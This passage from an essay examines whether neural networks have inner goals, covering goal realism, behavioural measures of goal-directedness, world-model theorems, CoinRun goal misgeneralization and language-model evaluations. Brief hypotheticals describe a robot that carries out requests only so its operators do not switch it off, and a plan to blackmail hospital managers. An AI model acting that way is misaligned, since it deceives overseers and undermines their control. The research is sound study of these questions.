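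Carlsmith's reply also supports the inner-cause claim. He says he buys a flight to New York because he wants to go there and represents both that goal and how the flight would achieve it. He worries that goal reductionism can't capture this explanation. The example is convincing for people, but it doesn't show that networks work the same way. Wentworth, who rejects most of Belrose and Pope's reasoning on this point, said in 2024 that their overall conclusion was probably mostly true of language models, though false of humans. He also doubted, with low confidence, that general-purpose search was a compact solution for the kinds of network then in use.

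The priority claim is ambiguous because behaviour can come first in the history of a goal even if the goal comes first every time the network acts. When a thermostat's target of 20 degrees makes the heating come on, the target explains the heating, but someone chose that target because of the heat it would produce. Similarly, training changes the weights because of how the network behaves, and the weights then determine how it behaves next. A reductionist can point out that reinforcement learning directly raises the probability of rewarded actions, but it does so by changing weights, and many different changes would raise that probability by the same amount while having different effects in other situations.

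Even if a network's goal is an inner state, factors such as the training data, the reward and the network's architecture explain why it has that state. Under Huemer's principle, we should start from those factors rather than spread our confidence evenly over possible goals. A realist can therefore reject the counting argument as firmly as Belrose and Pope do. The argument would be much more plausible if the network had a slot for a goal that training filled more or less at random.

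*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) raises a similar problem. Suppose we draw a random line across a circle. The probability that it is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside the circle depends on how we draw it. The probability is 1/3 if we pick the two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we pick a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if we pick the line's midpoint at random within the circle. Counting possible goals involves the same kind of choice, because it replaces a whole network with one property. In the discussion below the essay, a critic imagined an ideal agent with a "value-function slot" and asked what would happen if we filled it at random. The author replied that this is only one framework for thinking about intelligent networks, and that others could give much less pessimistic results.

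### Do goals depend only on behaviour?

Belrose and Pope's most careful argument for putting behaviour first is that goals *supervene* on behaviour, meaning that an agent's goal can't change without a change in what it would do in some possible situation. They say that anyone who disagrees has to accept that a goal could change with no practical consequences.

Suppose someone extends the table of corridor program B to cover every corridor it could be in, so that it always moves as program A does. If goals supervene on behaviour, the two programs must then have the same goals. A realist would deny this, since only A represents its destination. The difference also matters in practice, because A is much easier to redirect.

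Belrose and Pope could reply that editing a program is also a possible situation. But if we count every possible edit, almost any difference in how two systems work will show up somewhere in their "behaviour". The claim would then be true, but it would no longer give us a reason to prefer behaviour to mechanism.

Goals could supervene on behaviour without behaviour being more basic. With the rest of the program fixed, the stored number in A can't change without changing A's moves in some corridor, so the number supervenes on the moves even though it explains them. Belrose and Pope acknowledge that their argument isn't airtight.

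They add that goals may not supervene on brain states alone, because a change in a person's surroundings might change what she wants without changing her brain. Philosophers who believe this usually have cases like Twin Earth in mind, where two duplicates want different liquids. But two people with identical brains and bodies would also behave the same way when they saw and felt the same things. So these cases are just as much a problem for the claim that goals supervene on behaviour, unless we describe the behaviour by what it's directed at, as in "reaching for water".

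Supervenience is most plausible for people who only want to use a network as it is. If two networks would do the same thing in every situation, and nobody will edit them or train them further, then it hardly matters which one you have. In practice nobody can check every situation, and knowing the mechanism is one way to predict what a network will do in the rest.

Belrose and Pope also call goal realism "anti-Darwinian", because it led Fodor to argue that natural selection can't determine whether a frog aims at flies or at black dots. They think the mistake is to assume that the frog has an inner goal with perfectly precise content. But some signal in the frog makes it snap, whether or not there's a fact about which of the two the signal means, so a realist could accept that contents are often vague and still claim that goals are inner causes. Fodor's own theory also bases content on what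 causes the signal now, rather than on selection.

They conclude that evolution and training only have to produce systems that behave well in every situation they are likely to meet, which is easier than what Fodor thought they had to do. Wentworth thinks this is correct but very incomplete as a reply to Fodor. The maze agent behaved perfectly in every maze it was likely to meet in training, but people worry about what it does when the doors change to blue.

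### The hospital planner

Belrose and Pope's best argument uses an example of a system that does have an explicit inner objective. A hospital uses a program to plan operations. The program generates *N* plans with a language model and scores each one with a classifier, a network trained to estimate how likely a plan is to end in a malpractice lawsuit. It then picks the plan with the lowest estimate. Belrose and Pope argue that what the program pursues depends on the language model as well as the classifier, so its goal is not simply to minimise lawsuits.

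Suppose a program samples *N* plans from a language model and picks the one a classifier scores highest. Suppose also that, of all possible plans, the classifier gives its highest score to cleaning the operating theatre forever and never operating on anyone, and that the language model proposes this plan once in 1,000 draws on average. The program picks the plan whenever it appears among the *N* samples, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999^*N*.

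| Plans requested (*N*) | Chance that the cleaning plan appears | Bits of selection (log₂ *N*) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 3.3 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 6.6 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10 |
| 10,000 | more than 99.99% | 13.3 |

The hospital almost always gets a sensible operation with a fairly low risk of a lawsuit when the program chooses from ten plans, but a very clean operating theatre when it chooses from ten thousand. The classifier is the same in both cases, so the inner objective alone doesn't determine what the program does. In Hubinger and colleagues' terms, the search supplies only a few bits, and most of the selection has already happened in the language model. If the language model never proposes a plan, the search can't find it, however large *N* is.

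Belrose and Pope add that more search wouldn't make the program scheme. The classifier learned from past plans, so it gives the highest scores to plans with features that were associated with fewer lawsuits in the past. A plan to blackmail the hospital's managers into cancelling all surgery might actually prevent lawsuits, but it wouldn't score higher than a plan with even more cleaning.

A realist has a fairly good answer to the first part. A desire doesn't determine behaviour by itself. Someone who wants the cheapest flight can only choose among the flights she knows about, and she may pick a different one after looking at more websites. Her desire stays the same and helps cause each choice. The classifier also meets all four conditions for an internally represented objective. An engineer can read it, the program's choices depend on it, it's separate from the rest of the program, and if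 she replaced it with a classifier that estimated cost, the program would choose cheaper operations. The realist would just have to avoid describing the objective as "minimise lawsuits" when the classifier responds to something else.

But the language model also tends to propose operations that treat patients, because most of the plans it learned from did. When *N* is small, this tendency is the main reason that patients get treated, and it isn't part of the objective in the slot. So an engineer who found only the classifier would have found a real goal but would still misunderstand most of what the program does.

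The conclusion about scheming depends more on how the system scores plans. The classifier scores them by their resemblance to past plans. Hubinger and colleagues had in mind a network that predicts each plan's outcome and scores that. Such a network could give a high score to a plan unlike any in its training if it predicted that the plan would work. Belrose and Pope reply that any inner optimizer amounts to picking whatever an internal classifier scores highly, and they ask why classifiers that emerge in training should reward complicated real-world plans when the ones engineers train on purpose don't. That's a reasonable question about a classifier that scores only the wording of a plan. For a network with a good model of the world, the answer depends on how accurately it predicts the results of plans that nobody has tried.

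## What can be proved about goals from behaviour

The arguments about training would be easier to settle if we could observe a network in every situation it might meet. We can't, but we can ask whether a complete record of its behaviour would determine its goal. If it wouldn't, no set of behavioural tests could establish the goal without further assumptions.

### Behaviour or structure

The alignment researcher Adam Shimi once argued for defining goal-directedness purely by behaviour. In *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, he calls his earlier writing confused but keeps its main idea. People worry about goal-directed systems because of what those systems might do, so he wants a better account of which behaviours count as goal-directed. He adds that even a definition based on structure would have to pick out structures that lead to the right kind of behaviour. He still expects engineers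 to look inside a system, because that is probably the only tractable way to find out what it will do.

The fact that we care about behaviour doesn't mean that goals consist of behaviour. A doctor may care about measles only because of what it does to patients, but she still defines it by the virus that causes the symptoms. Goals could likewise be worth knowing about because they cause behaviour.

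Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, gives a tic-tac-toe version of programs A and B in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*. One player searches through the possible continuations of the game, and the other looks up every move in a table. They play identically until someone reverses the rules so that three in a row loses, and then only the player that searches still plays well. Shah thinks that when we say an agent is pursuing a goal, we intend to predict how it will act in new circumstances like these.

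So the two players do behave differently, though not in ordinary games. Shimi makes a similar point in his comments on *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness*, which describes two maze-solvers, one with good heuristics and one that searches, as different mechanisms with the same behaviour. He replies that their behaviour would match only in the mazes used for training and testing. If it matched in every situation, he would consider their internal differences irrelevant.

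The essay has a better example from computer science. A finite automaton is a machine that reads a string of symbols one at a time and then accepts or rejects it. In a deterministic automaton, each symbol leads to exactly one next state. A nondeterministic automaton can have several possible next states, and it accepts a string if any path through them ends in an accepting state. Every nondeterministic automaton has a deterministic equivalent that accepts the same strings, but the equivalent may be exponentially larger. For example, a nondeterministic automaton with 11 states can accept exactly those strings of 0s and 1s whose tenth symbol from the end is a 1, but a deterministic automaton needs 1,024 states.

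Because the two machines accept the same strings, "nondeterministic" can't strictly describe what a machine does. The essay therefore distinguishes two senses. A machine is *behaviourally* nondeterministic to the extent that its inputs and outputs are simpler to describe that way, and *mechanistically* nondeterministic if its internal transitions work that way. A deterministic machine that emulates a nondeterministic one is nondeterministic only in the behavioural sense.

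Similarly, a system is behaviourally goal-directed if attributing a goal to it helps predict what it does. It is mechanistically goal-directed if attributing a goal to it helps predict what is inside it, which should be roughly a compact goal and a process that optimises for it. If someone extended program B's table to cover every corridor, B would be only behaviourally goal-directed.

The essay conjectures that the two senses coincide under certain conditions, such as complicated goals and diverse environments. Shimi broadly agrees, at least for systems that are competent enough and generalise well enough. But the essay leaves open whether a mere collection of heuristics could reliably achieve complicated goals in diverse environments. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026) proposes going beyond observing behaviour and using interventions to distinguish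 systems that store goals from systems that only appear to have them.

### Agents and devices

To use the behavioural definition, we need a way to decide when a goal is the better description. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation. They describe a *device* directly, by a rule that gives an output for each input. They describe an *agent* by a function that it tries to maximise. An observer starts by giving each kind of description a probability of one half, watches the system act, and updates by Bayes' rule:

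P(agent | behaviour) = *M*<sub>agent</sub> / (*M*<sub>agent</sub> + *M*<sub>device</sub>).

Here *M*<sub>agent</sub> is the probability of the observed actions, averaged over the agent descriptions, and *M*<sub>device</sub> is the same probability averaged over the device descriptions.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each of their agents heads for one of the balloons by a shortest path. Each of their devices chooses a move based on the cell in front and the last move made. These two inputs have 24 possible combinations, and a rule assigns one of four moves to each, so there are hundreds of trillions of possible rules. Both agents and devices can make mistakes at some rate.

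The table gives the negative logarithm of the probability of the triangle's path under each kind of description, so a lower number means a better fit. A difference of 1 corresponds to odds of about 2.7 to 1.

| What the triangle did | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | device |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | agent |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 | agent |
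| Turned whenever it faced a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | device |
| Changed targets on the way, if agents may switch goals | 64.5 | 30.3 | agent |
| Took the same path, if agents may not switch goals | 64.5 | 92.1 | device |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | device, slightly |

Even the slow route to the balloon gives odds of nearly 100,000 to 1 in favour of "agent", because the balloon was hard to reach. The verdict on the triangle that changed targets depends entirely on whether the observer allows for agents that change goals. The wall-follower might also look more like an agent if "avoid walls" were one of the available goals, though Orseau and colleagues think a simple reactive rule removes the temptation to describe it that way. They call the resulting probability subjective because it depends on the observer's background knowledge.

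A program that contains a planner and a goal still maps inputs to outputs, so any agent is also a device. If the observer allows every computable device and favours short programs, describing an agent as a device adds at most the length of the planner to the description. This limits how strongly behaviour can favour the agent description. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising devices for computation time. But this scheme doesn't penalise agents for the time they spend planning, so almost everything may look like an agent, and they propose handicapping agents to compensate. It's hard to see how to determine the right handicap from behaviour.

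A high probability of being an agent also doesn't show that the system stores a goal. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the policy network in AlphaGo, the program that beat top human players at Go. This network plays well even without AlphaGo's search procedure. They say it strongly invites the intentional stance, because "it wants to win" is far shorter than a list of its weights. They place a thermostat on the borderline, since "keep the room near the target" is about as simple as "heat when it's colder than the target". Yet the thermostat certainly stores a target, and comparing how simple the descriptions are doesn't show whether the Go network stores a goal.

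Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, point out that Orseau and colleagues tested their method only in small gridworlds. Xu and Rivera also draw on the intentional stance, but they examine a policy's internals in more complex environments.

### Scoring a mouse

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) drop the comparison with devices and ask how much better a goal predicts a system's behaviour than random guessing does. Their example is a mouse in the middle of a small grid, with cheese equally likely to be on the left or right. The mouse can tell where the cheese is and moves towards it 80 percent of the time. Suppose its utility function *U* gives +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

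The hypothesis that the mouse wants cheese doesn't tell us how often it will make mistakes. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every average utility the mouse could achieve. For each, they take the policy that achieves it but is otherwise as random as possible, so as not to assume anything else about the mouse. (Randomness here means entropy, which is why they call their measure *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG.) For a single decision *d* in situation *s*, these policies have the form

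π<sub>β</sub>(*d* | *s*) = exp(β E[*U* | *d*, *s*]) / Σ<sub>*d*′</sub> exp(β E[*U* | *d*′, *s*]).

The number β says how strongly utility affects the choice. At β = 0, the mouse moves at random. As β grows, it becomes more likely to take the best action. The score of the mouse's actual policy π is

MEG<sub>*U*</sub>(π) = max<sub>β</sub> E<sub>π</sub>[ln π<sub>β</sub>(*d* | *s*) − ln(1/*k*)],

where *k* is the number of available actions. In words, we choose the β that best predicts the mouse, and then measure how much better its predictions are, on average, than a uniform guess.

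For the mouse, the best β makes e<sup>β</sup>/(e<sup>β</sup> + e<sup>−β</sup>) equal to 0.8, so β = ln 2, or about 0.69. The score is then

0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.376 − 0.183 ≈ 0.19.

The score is measured in nats, which are like bits but use natural logarithms. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score ln 2, or about 0.69, the highest possible score for one choice between two actions. A mouse that moved at random would score zero. Doubling every utility doesn't change the score, because halving β gives the same predictions. Longer tasks allow higher scores because each decision can add evidence, so the maximum for ten such choices is about 6.9.

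A mouse that goes towards the cheese only 20 percent of the time also scores 0.19 for the same utility function, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by saying they are measuring how unlikely it is that the mouse's results are an accident. They mention that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

The measure compares behaviour only with chance, so it can't distinguish program A from program B. In the original corridor, both would get the same score for any utility function. This is to be expected of a measure inspired by Dennett, but it means a high score is not evidence of an explicit representation.

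When nobody knows what the system might want, MacDermott and colleagues take the highest score over a class of utility functions. They prove that, in this case, if a system's decisions can affect a later outcome only through certain intermediate events, the system must score at least as high for those events as for the later outcome. For example, a system that is goal-directed about next week must also appear goal-directed about tomorrow. An observer can therefore find evidence of goal-directedness without waiting a week, but may have trouble identifying the system's final aim, since the means to that aim may score just as high.

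### Mazes without cheese

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their simplest counterexample, there is no cheese for the mouse to find. Nothing the mouse does changes how much cheese it gets, so every strategy is optimal, and wandering at random looks the same as looking for cheese. They say the definition therefore makes any agent goal-directed towards anything it can't influence.

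The formula still works in this example. Both directions now have the same utility, so π<sub>β</sub> is a uniform guess whatever β is, and the mouse scores zero. MacDermott and colleagues prove more generally that a system scores zero for any utility it can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge this in a footnote but reply that zero is also the highest possible score in the empty maze. They conclude that all behaviours there are equally goal-directed, rather than not goal-directed at all. This seems mistaken, because a score of zero means that the supposed goal doesn't help us predict the mouse's behaviour, whether or not another mouse could have scored higher.

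But a mouse that badly wanted cheese would also score zero in the empty maze. Okasha's example of a salmon swimming home to a dried-up stream raises a similar problem. The score measures what the mouse's behaviour reveals in a particular environment, and a realist would say that the mouse could have the desire even if its behaviour there doesn't reveal it. We could find out more by putting the mouse in another maze.

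The same calculation applies to two of Rajcic and Søgaard's other examples. A stone that can't move can't affect whether it gets the cheese, so it scores zero, as they accept it may. In the other example, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. If utility depends only on ending up in the black hole, both directions again have the same utility and the score is zero. Rajcic and Søgaard rightly say that the answer depends on how we formalise the situation, since a utility function that also depended on the route could give a positive score.

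Their objection about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, the protein in it, or not to be hungry. In the original maze, all of these goals predict the same moves, so each scores 0.19. An experimenter could separate the protein from the rest of the cheese and see which the mouse chooses, but a goal can always be described in more detail. Rajcic and Søgaard compare the goal of winning a tennis match with the goal of winning it in less than a certain number of minutes. This problem is much like deciding what the frog's signal means, except that the candidates here are goals.

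MEG, which measures how well a proposed goal predicts behaviour, doesn't solve this problem. Several proposed goals can predict the same behaviour equally well, and someone has to decide which variables to include before calculating anything.

Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice that can each observe the other's decision. If the mice decide simultaneously, each decision seems to depend on the other, and the diagram contains a loop, which an ordinary causal network doesn't allow. Game theory can handle some of these cases, but the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. A modeller can avoid the loop if each mouse sees only the other's previous move, or if the second mouse's policy stays fixed, so that she can treat it as part of the environment. But this doesn't help much when one mouse may be bluffing and the other is trying to tell.

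They conclude that goal-directedness indicates only how well a formal model fits a system. Fit can still be objective, because once we have fixed the environment, the variables and the utility function, everyone who does the calculation gets the same number, just as everyone can agree whether "ten black, ten white" shortens the description of Dennett's dots. But the observed behaviour doesn't determine which utility functions to try, and that choice matters a great deal.

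### Every behaviour is optimal for something

Any policy, however pointless, is optimal under a reward of 1 for doing what the policy does and 0 for doing anything else. It is also optimal if the reward is always 0, since then no policy does better.

Shah used a version of this point against the idea that rational behaviour implies goals. Decision theorists have proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain consistency conditions acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. According to *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Shah replied that any behaviour maximises some utility function but not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising a utility function is not enough to make behaviour goal-directed. An essay from the research group AI Impacts gives the example of a creature flopping around, which could be pursuing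 one exact history of its own flopping.

The essay objects that Shah's argument is only about logical implication. Consistency could make some behaviours much more likely without ruling any out. That's a fair reply, but to calculate those probabilities we need a view about which utility functions are likely in the first place.

A natural view is that simpler goals are more likely. If a creature makes 1,000 choices between two movements, a utility function that rewards exactly that sequence typically takes about 1,000 bits to specify. That is no shorter than listing the movements, so by Dennett's test the supposed goal isn't a real pattern. "Reach cell 5", by contrast, is short and predicts a program's moves in many corridors.

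Unfortunately, simplicity doesn't solve the whole problem. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that behaviour can't separate what an agent wants from how it plans. They split an agent into a reward and a *planner*, which is a way of turning a reward into a policy. We observe only the resulting policy, and very different pairs can produce it. Three of the pairs that fit programs A and B in the corridor are:

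| Planner | Reward | Resulting policy |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: choose the move with the highest reward | Closeness to cell 5 | Go to cell 5 and stay |
| Anti-rational: choose the move with the lowest reward | Distance from cell 5 | Go to cell 5 and stay |
| Fixed: go to cell 5 and stay, whatever the reward | None | Go to cell 5 and stay |

If *R* is closeness to cell 5, then distance from cell 5 is −*R*, so the anti-rational planner with −*R* makes the same moves as the rational planner with *R*. Watching the program in more cells won't distinguish the pairs, because they agree everywhere. Armstrong and Mindermann also showed that preferring simple explanations isn't enough to identify the right pair. The anti-rational pair differs from the rational one only by two sign changes, so its description is almost as short. The fixed planner needs only a description of the policy. Any other pair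 that produces the policy also specifies it, so its description can't be much shorter.

For program A, the choice between the rational and anti-rational pairs looks like a matter of notation. "Minimise distance" and "maximise closeness" describe the same program, and an engineer could change its destination under either description. The ambiguity matters more for agents that make mistakes. Suppose a woman loses at chess to her young son. She may be trying to win and playing badly, or trying to lose and succeeding. Her moves are the same either way, but anyone who wanted to help her would need to know which. Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies even to a complete record of what she would do and say, including how she would play in other games and what she would answer if asked.

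In practice, people settle such questions by making assumptions about how others think. Taking Dennett's stance means assuming that the system is rational. A realist would prefer to look inside the system. In program A, replacing the stored 5 with a 2 changes the destination, which is a reason to reject the fixed planner as an account of how A works. But this experiment edits the program, so its result is not evidence from the original program's behaviour.

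*Inverse reinforcement learning*, the usual method for inferring a reward from behaviour, also relies on an assumption about planning, often that the agent is optimal. Varied observations are much more useful under such an assumption. If we assume that the maze agent gets what it wants whenever it can, its choices between blue doors and red objects will show which it prefers. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) states that even an optimal policy fully determines the reward only if we know that policy in multiple environments.

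Predicting the goals of future AIs from their training raises a related problem. Redwood Research points out that rival predictions have the same justification. An AI that pursues reward for its own sake, one with a collection of context-dependent tendencies, and one with an almost arbitrary long-term goal could all behave in ways that training rewards.

### What competence requires

We can still prove something substantial about some systems' internals from their behaviour. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that can achieve many kinds of goals must have learned a model of its environment, meaning something that approximately gives *P*<sub>*ss*′</sub>(*a*), the probability that taking action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′.

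The theorem has the following conditions:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. Its probabilities don't change over time, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- The agent sees the full state of the environment and chooses its actions without randomness.
- The agent receives a goal as part of its input. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals or a choice between sequences, and its *depth* is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence.
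- For every goal of depth up to *n*, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is its maximum failure rate.

For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine in a series of steps or find an engineer and alert her. A competent robot will look for the engineer if the repair is likely to fail, so its choice reveals something about how likely the repair is to work.

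For *n* greater than 1, Richens and colleagues show that the policy determines an estimate of each probability *P* with an error of at most

√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))].

Suppose pressing a button opens a door 80 percent of the time, and the agent has a maximum failure rate of 10 percent. At depth 11, the error is at most about 0.19. This bound falls to about 0.06 at depth 101 and 0.02 at depth 1,001. So an agent that can pursue longer sequences of sub-goals must have more accurate information about the door.

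In the proof, the agent chooses between two incompatible goals. Suppose it must press the button ten times, and first chooses whether to aim for the door opening at most *r* times or more than *r* times. If *r* is 7, "more than 7" is the better choice, with a probability of about 68 percent. If *r* is 8, "at most 8" is better, with a probability of about 62 percent. A perfect agent therefore switches from "more than *r*" to "at most *r*" when *r* goes from 7 to 8, and from this we can infer that the door opens roughly 8 times in 10. An imperfect agent may switch at a slightly different point, but the limit on its failure rate also limits the error in this estimate.

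The guarantee is weak for transitions that almost never happen. The error can be large compared with their probability, and a competent agent may not have learned about them. Richens and colleagues also prove that the result doesn't extend to agents that are competent only at goals about the next step. Even if such an agent is optimal, its policy puts no useful limit on any transition probability. So an agent needs a world model only when it must pursue goals over several steps.

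They tested the idea in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's condition, but the average error in the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, as the theorem would suggest. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't see everything and act partly at random. It also proves that less general agents already contain enough information to recover a model.

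In this theorem, "contain" means only that someone can extract the world model from the policy. The model is therefore decodable, which is the weakest of the four senses introduced earlier. Richens and colleagues say they haven't shown that the agent uses the model, for planning or anything else. The theorem doesn't depend on how the agent works inside, so in principle it would apply to a huge table that listed the right action for every situation and goal, much like Block's conversation machine. The table would encode the probability that the door opens, although that probability wouldn't appear in any entry.

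The theorem also doesn't show that the agent has an objective of its own, because the experimenter supplies the goals. The policy takes a situation and a goal and returns an action. If the experimenter asks for a repaired machine, the robot repairs it, and if she asks for an engineer, the robot finds one. Something in the robot must carry information about the request while it works, because its actions depend on the request. But this follows from the assumption that the robot can do what it is asked, and doesn't require a lasting aim in its weights.

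Richens and colleagues present their theorem as completing a set of three methods. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from a policy and a world model, and their own method recovers the world model from a policy and a goal. One could try to combine the last two by using assigned tasks to recover a robot's world model, then using that model to infer what the robot pursues when it has no assignment. This would still require an assumption about how the robot plans, for the reason Armstrong and Mindermann gave.

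Even perfect performance on assigned tasks wouldn't reveal why the robot does them. One robot might simply carry out whatever request it receives. Another might have a lasting aim of its own and carry out requests so that its operators don't switch it off. If both gave the same answers to the experimenter's questions about the door, she would recover the same world model from each.

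## Behavioural tests of what a network pursues

An experimenter cannot observe a network in every situation, but she can choose informative ones. She finds two things that always occurred together in training, separates them, and sees which one the network pursues. The maze with blue doors and red objects was an imaginary test of this kind. Researchers have run real ones, first on small game-playing networks and then on language models.

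### The coin at the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a network on levels where the coin, the only source of reward, was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they moved the coin to random places, the network still got past enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this *goal misgeneralization* because the network kept its skills in the new levels but seemed to pursue the wrong goal.

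Counting coins can hide the failure, since a character running right hits many of them by accident. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) describes a repeat of the experiment in which the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13 percent of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50 percent. The difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

A little variety in training largely removes the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that agents did much better if the coin was in a random place in just 2 percent of training levels. If an agent that ignores the coin still hits it about half the time, it would miss the coin in only about 1 percent of training levels, yet that was enough to change what the agents learned. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, scattered coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level,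 and the agent then handled coins anywhere in a level. Sometimes more variety is needed. In a maze game where the cheese was always in the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues' agent kept using the location as a guide until the cheese had varied over quite a large region in training.

The CoinRun agents that learned to seek coins, like the networks that learned addition, are a problem for anyone who predicts a network's goal by counting possibilities. But the test levels were much like the few randomised training levels, so we can infer little from the result about how the agents would behave in levels that differed more.

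### Was the edge its goal?

We could say that the original agent's goal was the wall at the right-hand edge, or just that it learned to go right. Both descriptions predict the same behaviour in ordinary levels, because the wall stops the character. Langosco and colleagues therefore made the wall permeable. An agent whose goal was the wall should stop there, or come back after passing through it. Their agent reached the wall 114 times and ran straight through it every time.

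So "it learned to go right" predicts the agent's behaviour better than "its goal was the edge". As with the chess program and its queen, restating the goal as "be as far right as possible" adds something only if it predicts other behaviour that serves the same end. Suppose the only way past a pit starts with a ladder to the character's left, and no training level had ladders. An agent that wanted to be further right, and could work out what ladders do, would first go left, while an agent with a habit of moving right and jumping over things would get stuck.

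The network also had a second output, called the critic, which estimated how much reward was still to come. Training used these estimates to improve the part that chooses moves, called the actor. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no noticeable difference. In the levels with the permeable wall, the estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor kept running. After training, the actor's moves don't depend on the critic's output. Someone who took the critic's estimates for the agent's goal would have decoded something that was not guiding its behaviour.

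Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization using Orseau and colleagues' comparison between agents and devices. On a small grid, they calculated a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's old location came from an agent. For a policy that had memorised one route and moved at random elsewhere, the probability was about 0.07. They didn't do the calculation for CoinRun, and they say it quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

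They also say that their work doesn't demonstrate mesa-optimization. The test with the moved coin rules out a coin-seeking policy, with or without an inner objective. But a network that searched for routes to the far right and one that followed rules for jumping and running right would both miss the coin, so the test can't distinguish between them.

### Making the outcome worthless

Animal psychologists have a test that comes closer. A rat may press a lever because it wants food and has learned that pressing produces it, or the sight of the lever may trigger pressing because pressing has produced food there before. In "The Intentionality of Animal Action" (1990), Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson set two conditions for explaining an action by a belief and a desire. The action must depend on what the animal has learned about its consequences, and on how much the animal currently values the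 outcome.

*Outcome devaluation* tests the second condition:

1. A rat learns to press a lever for sugar pellets.
2. Away from the lever, the experimenter makes the rat ill after it eats the pellets, until it stops eating them.
3. The rat goes back to the lever, which no longer delivers anything.

The lever delivers no pellets during the test, because otherwise the rat could learn afresh that pressing leads to something nasty. Without pellets, the rat can press less from the start only by combining what it learned at the lever with what it learned elsewhere about the pellets. In the classic experiments, moderately trained rats did press less, while extensively trained rats often kept pressing. Psychologists call an action goal-directed if it declines in this test and a habit if it persists.

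A rat with an inner objective should behave differently here from one with a set of heuristics. A rule that links the lever directly to pressing includes nothing about pellets, so an illness suffered elsewhere wouldn't change it. If the rat stops pressing, its behaviour must depend on information it carries about the outcome. This is close to what Fodor requires, though it doesn't show what form the information takes.

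To run the test on a CoinRun agent that does seek coins, we could train the network a little more in an empty room where touching a coin loses points, then return it to ordinary levels without further training. Setting the coin's reward to zero without this extra training would not change the network. If the agent plans routes using a single stored value for coins, it should stop heading for them even from the other end of a level. If it has a separate rule for each kind of situation, it should still run and jump towards the coin, and perhaps turn away only when it is next to it. The result would be harder to interpret than a rat's, because the extra training changes weights that many rules may share and so could weaken habits too.

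One of Langosco and colleagues' other games looks a bit like a devaluation test. The agent gets a reward for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to collect the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed the keys it already held.

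That looks like a habit, but an agent that had come to want keys for their own sake would behave in much the same way. An experimenter can offer the rat a pellet to check that it no longer wants one. There was no such check for the keys. They no longer earned reward, but the agent may still have valued them, if it valued anything.

### Ability and effort

Language models allow another kind of test, because an experimenter can simply tell them what to pursue. But a model that fails may lack the ability rather than the goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore ask how fully a model uses the abilities it has. Their score is

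(actual result − random result) / (attainable result − random result),

where the attainable result is what the model would get if it made full use of its relevant abilities. If random choices give a tower of 15 cm, full use of the model's abilities would give 18 cm, and the model builds one of 17 cm, it scores two thirds. A weak model can score 1 by doing as well as it can.

In one task, the model has to pick two blocks and stack them into the tallest possible tower. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model can measure them any number of times, but each reading has a typical error of 10 percent. To find the height the model could reach, Everitt and colleagues ask it only to estimate a block's height. They then simulate a builder whose errors are as large as the model's and who stacks the two blocks that seem tallest. In other tasks, the model divides blocks into two towers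 of similar height or builds towers while random events disrupt the work.

They tested eight models in March and April 2025, and most fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take more readings, and continued without taking them. Longer conversations don't fully explain the shortfall, because the Gemini models generally did better when they worked through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation.

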